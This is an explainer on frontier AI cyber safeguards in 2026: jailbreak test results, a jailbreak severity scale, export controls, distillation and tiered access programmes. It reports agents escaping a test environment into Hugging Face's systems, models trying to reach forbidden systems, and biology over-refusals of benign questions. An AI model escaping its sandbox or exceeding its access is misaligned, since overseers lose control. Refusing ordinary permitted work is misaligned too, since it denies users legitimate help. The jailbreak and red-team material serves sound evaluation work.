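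The institute tested Astra with its protections against cyberattacks switched off. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI replied that the public version has stricter limits and requires separate verification for access to its cybersecurity functions. The test network was also smaller and simpler than a real company's. It had no cloud services, no real users and no security staff watching for intruders, so the test did not show whether Astra could stay undetected. Still, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought the network was probably better defended than many real ones.

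Fable 5.2 shares its weights with Mythos 5.2, so a customer who got past all of Fable's filters would have most of the capabilities Anthropic reserves for vetted users. How restricted these capabilities are depends on how hard it is to find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should stop.

### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. In Anthropic's classification, a minor jailbreak gets the model to do something that its classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

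The difference is especially large in cybersecurity because an attack takes many steps. OpenAI expects that a model would need dozens to hundreds of turns to give an attacker meaningful help. If a jailbreak gets past the safeguards on 95% of turns and a single block ends the attempt, the chance of getting through 100 turns is 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). If the jailbreak works on 99.9% of turns, the chance is 90%. A real attacker can often try again after a block, so the true difference is smaller, but OpenAI has good reason to worry less about a jailbreak that works for only one request.

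### Tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

These are the main published results on universal jailbreaks for the models released between June and September:

| Model | Tester | Effort | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Bug-bounty participants | Over 1,000 hours | None |
| Fable 5 | UK AI Security Institute | A brief first test | Progress towards one |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AI Security Institute | Several rounds | Found in every round, often within hours |
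| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's automated search | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | Found, then blocked |
| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours | None |

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for the flaws they report. If the participants found a universal jailbreak once every 330 hours on average, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. Finding none in that time makes it very unlikely that such testers need only a few dozen hours, but they might need several hundred. A criminal group or a government could spend that much time, and might also have more skilled people.

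An Anthropic partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning a cyberattack, writing exploits or evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 published jailbreak techniques. An attacker therefore can't count on a published jailbreak to work. But the test did not cover long conversations, in which an attacker can adapt to the model's responses.

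The UK institute's partial success suggests that a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 exists. Anthropic doesn't deny this, and thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and costly to develop that it can detect and stop attackers before they use one on a large scale. In the system card, which SC Media quotes, it described breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult", though not impossible.

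The institute's results for GPT-5.6 are more worrying. Some of its testers' jailbreaks worked on long tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. However, the testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked, none of which a real attacker would have. So the results show that experts with inside information can break the safeguards quickly, but they don't show how long an outsider would need.

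OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. The institute found a new jailbreak in every round, which also suggests that the earlier fixes did not remove the underlying weakness.

OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 80 years of work by one Nvidia A100 chip. The company then tested the best jailbreak it found using CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of tasks, and after further fixes it solved none, though that result applies only to this one attack. Four private testing organisations also looked for universal jailbreaks for more than a month, and OpenAI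 says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

The institute had only a short first look at Fable 5, but it tested GPT-5.6 repeatedly and with detailed inside information, so the table doesn't show that Anthropic's safeguards are stronger than OpenAI's.

The long-term trend is also unclear. In December 2025, the institute reported that it had bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models (Computer Weekly, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*). About half a year later, it often needed only hours for GPT-5.6. That isn't obviously an improvement, although the testers' access and experience may have changed too.

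### Results for newer models

Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that Anthropic uses internally. Three outside organisations also tested it. One of them, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Another, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker that got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions and no working exploits in 24 scenarios built around known vulnerabilities.

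Trajectory Labs, the third tester, sent over 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that its policy allows the work in one of them. Of the other ten, six led to no working exploit, and four led to one only with the help of a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well on their own, but that is a prediction, not a test result. If it is wrong, Fable's safeguards may miss some of the help an attacker gets, because Anthropic's classifiers can't monitor what the attacker does with another company's model.

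Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is as well protected as Fable 5.1 despite far fewer blocks, Help Net Security reports. That can be true if the company removed only blocks on harmless requests. But some of those blocks formed the safety margin that limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, so outside testers should check the claim.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits new training techniques, so these figures probably measure the model's trained refusals more than the filters around it. OpenAI also found Astra more robust over long tasks.

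OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 had become less resistant to jailbreaks during development. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it changed the conditions under which both models refuse high-risk requests, but considers the problem only partly solved. A newer model therefore isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak, even when a jailbreak would unlock more capabilities.

### The export controls of June 2026

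The jailbreak with the largest political consequences so far was minor, in Anthropic's view. Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

According to Anthropic, the US government learned of the researchers' report and then applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after the launch. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

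Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government, Amazon and other partners. It found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not given access to any of the cyber abilities that distinguish Mythos-class models.

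In response, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also wrongly blocks more requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The government therefore approved the version with fewer safeguards first. That order makes sense if it was mainly concerned about who could use the models, since Anthropic already knew the organisations that had Mythos.

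If Anthropic's comparison is right, the suspension did almost nothing to keep these vulnerabilities from attackers, who could have found them with other models. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, although the report was about Fable's safeguards. The best argument for acting at once is that the comparison took time. By 12 June, the researchers had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail, but it might not have been clear whether the same technique would also unlock something much worse. Anthropic also had a strong interest in finding that the problem was small, which is a reason to want an independent comparison as well.

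### Measuring what a jailbreak adds

Anthropic argued that the episode had been so disruptive partly because governments and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Cyber Jailbreak Severity runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

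| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | Already public |

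Capability gain is scored first. If a jailbreak scores zero, the assessment stops and the rating is CJS-0, however easy and widely known the technique is. The reasoning is that a bypass matters only to the extent that it gives an attacker something other available tools would not.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same output today would provide no capability gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

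By this standard, the Amazon technique would probably rate CJS-0 or slightly higher. The UK institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 would score much higher on capability gain and breadth because they kept the model's abilities intact through long offensive tasks. They would score lower on discoverability as long as the institute keeps them secret.

A weakness of the scale is that testers may try a new jailbreak only on easy problems. If the jailbroken model finds a flaw that any model can find, they could score the jailbreak zero and stop, even though it might also have worked on a flaw that only Mythos can find. They need to try it on hard tasks before concluding that it adds nothing.

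The scale also depends on what other companies sell. If a competitor released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the capability gain from jailbreaking Fable would fall, but the world would be no safer. Counting a smaller gain is right for a single attack, because blocking Fable wouldn't stop an attacker who could use the other model. But the same reasoning is dangerous as a policy for the whole industry, because each company could cite the others' models as a reason to relax its own safeguards.

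Anthropic lets assessors raise a rating above the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak produced a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique worked only once.

The company uses the same test to decide what Fable should block. It aims to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and considers finding the rest low-risk. Fable will therefore probably block less as competing models improve, which may be one reason Fable 5.1 can search source code for flaws.

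In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. That is a weaker claim than having found no universal jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak that took months to develop and stayed secret could rank below critical on the severity scale.

### Can weaker models find the same flaws?

A weaker model that reproduces a stronger model's discovery has not necessarily matched the stronger model's ability. A tester who already knows where a vulnerability is can show the weaker model the right piece of code and ask what is wrong with it, whereas the stronger model had to pick out that code from a whole program. Anthropic did not say how much help it gave the weaker models in its comparison.

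The same objection applies to claims that small or open models can reproduce vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found. An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code), five of which contain a serious flaw. Two models each recognise 80% of the flawed functions, but the weaker model also wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, while the stronger model wrongly flags 0.1%.

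| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions recognised, if shown only those | 80% | 80% |
| Real flaws reported in the whole program | 4 | 4 |
| False alarms in the whole program | About 500 | About 10 |
| Share of reports that are real | 0.8% | 29% |

A test that used only the five flawed functions would show no gap between the models. Across the whole program, someone would have to check about 126 of the weaker model's reports to find each real flaw, compared with three or four of the stronger model's. Anthropic's scale accounts for this by assigning a lower capability gain to a jailbreak whose useful results are hidden among many false ones.

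The objection is weaker when a computer can check the reports. If a suspected flaw should make a program crash, an attacker can test it by running the program and discard the report if there is no crash. Filtering out false alarms then takes computing time rather than an expert's attention, and a cheap model's lower price may make up for the extra computing. Flaws in a program's logic, such as a missing permission check, often have no such simple test.

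OSS-Fuzz gives a fairer comparison because the models get a starting point in the software but no hints about the flaw. The results Anthropic published in September, which add Mythos 5.1, show the same split between finding flaws and exploiting them:

| Model | Trials in which it found a flaw | Targets with complete control of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
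| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |

So the cheaper Opus 5 can find about as many flaws as the Mythos models without being told where to look. But Opus 5 is not a small or open model, and the test counts easy and hard flaws equally. The unnamed security firm's results suggest that Mythos is still better at finding the hard ones.

The gap in writing exploits matters more for safeguards than the gap in finding flaws. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 wrote a complete exploit in 98.0% of attempts, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. Attackers can already buy access to models that point out ordinary flaws, so a jailbreak that only gets Fable to do the same adds little. A jailbreak that gets it to write reliable exploits would add a lot, at least until cheaper or open models catch up.

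### Copying by outsiders

An outsider can also try to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). This requires no jailbreak, because most useful questions are harmless. If the copier releases the new model's weights, as Moonshot AI does with Kimi K3, anyone can run the copy without the original developer's filters, and nobody can withdraw it.

On 22 July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports both statements but also cites Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, who said that Fable 5 hadn't been public long enough for a company to collect its answers, train a model on them and release it.

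The suspension strengthens Hancock's point. Fable 5 was available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so it had been public for about 25 days by the day of the accusation. That is very little time to build a large model from scratch, but it might be enough to collect answers for a short final round of training on a nearly finished model. In that case, distillation would have contributed to Kimi K3 but would not be its source. Moonshot could also have used answers from older Claude models, but that would be a different accusation.

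Kimi K3's fourth place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index doesn't prove that Moonshot copied another model, because a model can score highly without copying. Records of Moonshot-linked accounts collecting model outputs on a large scale would be much better evidence. Anthropic might have had such records because of its 30-day retention rule.

Even a successful copy of Fable 5 would lack some of Mythos 5's abilities. Requests about exploits or dangerous biology went to Opus 4.8, so a copier would have collected few of Mythos's best answers on those subjects. But if the copy learned Fable's general programming and reasoning skills, they could still make it better at cyber tasks, as such skills did for Opus 5.

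Anthropic has added API restrictions to its fallback, and OpenAI reported stronger protections against unauthorised distillation with GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's step and hoped the two companies were working together. Cooperation would help if copiers who meet resistance at one company move to the other.

Anthropic says its methods reduced the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. If collection grows in proportion to effort, a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as much effort to collect the same amount. That could be enough to stop a small company, but a well-funded one might pay for more accounts, or accept less data and choose its questions more carefully. The figure also doesn't show how good a model someone could train with the data they still get.

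## Who may use the strongest version, and what follows from that?

Anthropic and OpenAI give access to their strongest models in stages. Their own staff use new models first, including some that the companies may never sell. Government institutes and independent evaluators then test the models planned for release. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Vetted users and the public get access last. They sometimes get the same model on the same day, as with Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, but vetted users can do more with it.

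### From 50 partners to individual applicants

Anthropic itself chose the first outside users of a Mythos model. In April, it gave Mythos Preview to the launch partners of Project Glasswing and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, about 50 in all. In June, it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It looked for organisations whose software would cause catastrophic harm if an attacker compromised it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

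The June export controls interrupted the expansion. Mythos 5 returned first to more than 100 US institutions, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. In September, Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.1 to organisations in the United States.

In October, Anthropic began taking general applications for Mythos through its Cyber Verification Program. The program had previously offered only Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, two of which allow penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses).

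| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

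An individual, such as a bug-bounty hunter, needs a paid subscription, government photo ID and a description of their security work. Red Team Access requires much more. A testing firm can qualify with, for example, recent credit for a published vulnerability or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent client reference or redacted report. Every Red Team applicant must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and other security measures.

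Approval covers only an applicant's own systems, and a company that wants to use Mythos on behalf of clients must apply again for each service. Every tier prohibits some requests, including those for mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and anything with a stated malicious purpose. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a team with Specialized Access still can't use Mythos for virology. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may block some permitted work.

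Anthropic can refuse an organisation that meets the technical requirements. In its October rules, Anthropic said it considers whether someone could force an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Glasswing members move to Specialized Access and don't have to apply again for current models.

Mythos is much less exclusive than it was in April. A freelance researcher on Anthropic's Pro plan can apply for Mythos 5.2 and may get an answer in two days, though Pro subscribers pay separately to use it. As the number of users grows, security depends more on identity checks and monitoring, and an attacker could try to steal an approved account instead of finding a jailbreak. This helps explain why, from 15 December, even Defense Access requires phishing-resistant logins and bans long-lived access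 keys.

Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the system to banks' know-your-customer checks. A bank learns what is normal for a customer and looks for departures from it. Penetration testers look abnormal by that standard even when a client has authorised every step. The tiers partly answer this objection, because they let Anthropic judge penetration testers by different rules from ordinary programmers. Helton also questions whether Anthropic's main concern is safety or its legal liability for breaches.

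### Biology programmes and Daybreak

Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It relaxes the Mythos safeguards for professional research and leaves the others in place. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced in August that the first participants had enrolled, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites researchers to apply. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* describes a similar programme, which customers may use for work such as vaccine development, genomics and public health, provided their institution has authorised the research.

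OpenAI admits individuals and organisations to its Daybreak programme. It verifies applicants' identities, requires legal attestations and monitors use. Since September, it has also required a hardware security key for every individual account. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, members of the Blue tier get general models without the usual filters, while the Red tier, which includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, requires separate approval.

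OpenAI planned an extra stage for GPT-6 Astra, in which a small group of testers would get access to advanced cyber work before members of Daybreak Blue. The model also refuses a wider range of cyber requests from public accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, so two ordinary customers may get different answers to the same question.

### Access through a product

An organisation can benefit from Mythos without being able to prompt it. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. Any Claude Enterprise customer can have it use Mythos 5.2, even if they aren't in the Cyber Verification Program.

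Anthropic considers this less risky than direct access because the customer can't steer the model towards an attack. The customer chooses a code repository and gets a list of findings, each with a category, severity rating, confidence rating and suggested repair. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), anyone who wants to work on a repair interactively has to use a model they already have access to, and a person must approve each patch.

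The separation isn't complete, because an attacker can use a vulnerability report to locate weaknesses. Anthropic intends the product for code that customers own, but a dishonest customer could copy an open-source project, scan it and keep the findings. That customer would still need to write an exploit. Claude Security therefore gives customers access to Mythos's ability to find vulnerabilities, where it is only somewhat better than cheaper models, but not its ability to write exploits, where it is much better.

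Security companies extend this approach to organisations without security specialists. Anthropic is working with partners to put Mythos into products that hospitals and utilities already use. OpenAI's Daybreak partners, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare, plan to use its cyber models to protect their own customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

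### Should defenders get the stronger version first?

A software flaw is useful to an attacker until the developer fixes it and users install the fix. If defenders get a stronger model some months before attackers get a comparable one, they can fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. The benefit depends on how long the lead lasts and how much defenders can fix in that time.

In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and thought those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had one sooner, announcing on 1 September that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer. But OpenAI sells Astra with safeguards, so defenders may have stayed ahead of criminals for longer than Anthropic stayed ahead of its competitors.

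Defenders have found many flaws. By the start of June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical, an average of about 200 each in two months. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has worked with Anthropic all year. Its engineer Brian Grinstead told Anthropic that the bugs remaining in Firefox had become fewer and subtler with each new Claude model, and that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1.

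Grinstead's first observation supports the argument better than any total. If the bugs are running out, Firefox is becoming permanently harder to attack. But the doubling also means the previous model missed many bugs, so an attacker with a newer model than the defender's could still find some.

OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine, and reported them to Google, which has issued a fix. The model also found at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical flaws in a database and more than 400 in the core of another operating system. In August OpenAI was still working with partners to disclose and repair those flaws. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, an early user, said that in under a day the model had finished work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of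 occasional effort.

All these figures count discovered flaws, but finding a flaw protects people only after someone repairs it. Anthropic describes checking, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck. In a made-up example, defenders know of 10,000 serious flaws and can repair 500 a month, so a six-month lead lets them repair 3,000. A better model that found 20,000 flaws would help them choose the worst 3,000, but it wouldn't let them repair any more. Doubling the speed of repair would let them repair 6,000.

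Anthropic has responded by shifting some of its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos to write patches. In August the company also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, but the fund consists of credits for using Claude, which can help maintainers draft patches but can't pay volunteers to check them.

Slow patching weakens the argument for giving defenders a lead, but it doesn't make the lead a disadvantage. A flaw that defenders have found but not fixed is no more dangerous than one nobody has found, as long as the reports stay secret. Once a fix is public, though, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what was wrong. Organisations that take months to install updates may therefore face more attacks while everyone else becomes safer.

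Many organisations also lacked access to the stronger model. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argues in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* that giving a capability to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle". He preferred a release that let everyone examine their own code. Glasswing's partners can still protect many more organisations than their own, because one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. But they can't repair the custom software that a small company runs.

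Boehm was speaking about the launch of Fable 5, but the public couldn't use an Anthropic flagship to search for flaws until Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic doesn't consider 200 organisations enough either. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

The attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face shows what can go wrong when defenders have less access to frontier models than an attacker. OpenAI was testing agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. While looking for a way to solve a test, the agents broke out of their isolated environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took days to notice. According to Alex Goller of Illumio, Hugging Face's responders couldn't use frontier models during the incident.

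Goller works for a security vendor, not Hugging Face, so his account is second-hand, but it is plausible given the high refusal rates Axios reported. If he is right, the agents were using abilities that safeguards denied to the people trying to stop them. Helping the makers of important software months in advance would not have solved this. A company under attack needs access within hours, so even a two-day review is too slow unless the company applied before the attack.

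The evidence for early access is strongest for organisations that maintain widely used software and can repair it quickly. Others may benefit more from a scanning product or prior approval for emergencies than from early access.

### Biologists and AI researchers

Fable 5's biology restrictions angered researchers as soon as the model returned in July. Users reported that it wouldn't explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). Derya Unutmaz, a physician, gave up on the model after it refused to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Anthropic's August update let through most school and medical questions, but professional biologists still need the verification programme to use a Mythos-class model.

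In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues more broadly that those who want restrictions should bear the burden of proof, because all technology can do harm as well as good. The biologist thinks Anthropic hasn't shown that its models make mass killing easier than other technologies do. The biologist also argues that slow laboratory work limits how fast biology advances, so even a superhuman model couldn't discover a new drug by reasoning alone.

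That second argument supports both sides. If experiments are the bottleneck, Mythos gives a weapons developer little help, and a drug researcher loses little by not having it. The restrictions do the most good and the most harm if the model is as useful as Anthropic believes. The good and harm may still be unequal, because Anthropic is worried about a single misuse that could be catastrophic.

In its reply to critics, Anthropic said its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help they couldn't find elsewhere. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes accounts that the company closed this year. One researcher used American servers to hide that they were in a region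 where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Another wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how easily it spreads and evades immunity.

Anthropic couldn't tell whether these researchers meant any harm, and the work could have had legitimate uses. The cases are therefore weak evidence that people are using Claude to build weapons, but better evidence for checking identities. The text a classifier checks is much the same whoever wrote the grant proposal, whereas a verification programme can require applicants to say which laboratory will do the work and who oversees it.

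Anthropic decides who may use Mythos, but it may also come to compete with drug companies that apply for access. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company has built a laboratory for physical experiments and intends to run drug programmes. A spokesperson said the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery, and the company's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said it is always balancing faster medical research against the risks.

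AI researchers who want Anthropic's help to build frontier models have no programme to apply to. Anthropic kept its limits on such work after the June backlash, and its two verification programmes cover only cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's own researchers can use models that it hasn't released.

Anthropic's concern about less careful developers is a reason to limit how much it helps competitors, but it applies much less to academics who study how models fail. A third programme, for safety researchers, could distinguish these academics from competitors, as the biology programme distinguishes a vaccine laboratory from an anonymous account.

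### Models that only staff use

Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published in November 2026, reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. In internal tests, the models were hard to contain or control. Many employees no longer believe the strongest ones can be released safely. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

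Staff are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold models back.

The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic's reply, since a model that OpenAI had not released to anyone outside the company took part in an attack on another company. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. OpenAI was therefore testing strong models internally with weaker safeguards than its public products had. Companies often have a reason to do this, because safeguards interfere with measuring what a model can do, but it means that the most capable models may also be the least restricted.

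OpenAI has since tightened its internal controls and reports that Astra behaves better. In tests based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its public safeguards tried to reach forbidden systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. This is encouraging unless Astra recognised that it was being tested, but it doesn't show how later internal models behave.

It is hard to measure how far the public is behind company staff, but a mathematical project gives a rough idea. In September, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in a language that a computer can check line by line. Dozens of agents running an unreleased model had written it in 11 days under one researcher. Two months later, the public model Fable 5.2 did the same job in 30 hours with many more agents, as Anthropic describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

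This comparison is useful because it shows that a public model could do the task about two months after Anthropic announced that an internal one had done it. It doesn't show that Fable 5.2 was better at mathematics. Eleven days is 264 hours, so the second team was 8.8 times as fast, but if the agents could divide the work perfectly, a team 8.8 times as large would account for the whole difference.

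The full lag was longer, because Anthropic had the unreleased model before it published the proof. By November its staff may also have had a better model, in which case the public had caught up only with Anthropic's earlier one. The same lag in months can mean very different gaps in ability, depending on how quickly models are improving.

Safeguards make the lag much longer in some fields. Anthropic's first partners could use Mythos Preview to write exploits in April, and eight months later Fable still blocks that work. For such tasks, the public may have to wait for another company to release a comparable model with fewer restrictions. Safeguards should add little delay in mathematics, because a proof would not normally trigger a classifier.

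### What outsiders can check

When a company releases a model, outsiders can read its system card, run their own tests and compare the results. If it keeps the model internal, they depend largely on what the company chooses to share. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an unusually detailed check of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend.

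METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capability stops being a reason for reassurance as models improve, and the models Axios described in November may already be much more capable than those Anthropic had in July.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has agreed to give independent safety teams access similar to that of employees, according to Business Today's *AI driven drug discovery race*. How useful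 this access is will depend on which models the teams can examine and whether they can publish what they find.

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months, but these summaries aren't public.

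SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but defines such incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify on that ground. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers. This is especially important for internal models, because employees may be the only people who know about a problem.

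New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Neither state requires a company to get permission before its staff start using a new model.

The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the market. Its introductory text exempts a model used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A company that uses an internal model to write much of the code for its products might find it hard to claim this exemption. The Act separately exempts research and testing before release. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent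 hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think this exemption covers the two companies' tests.

On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.
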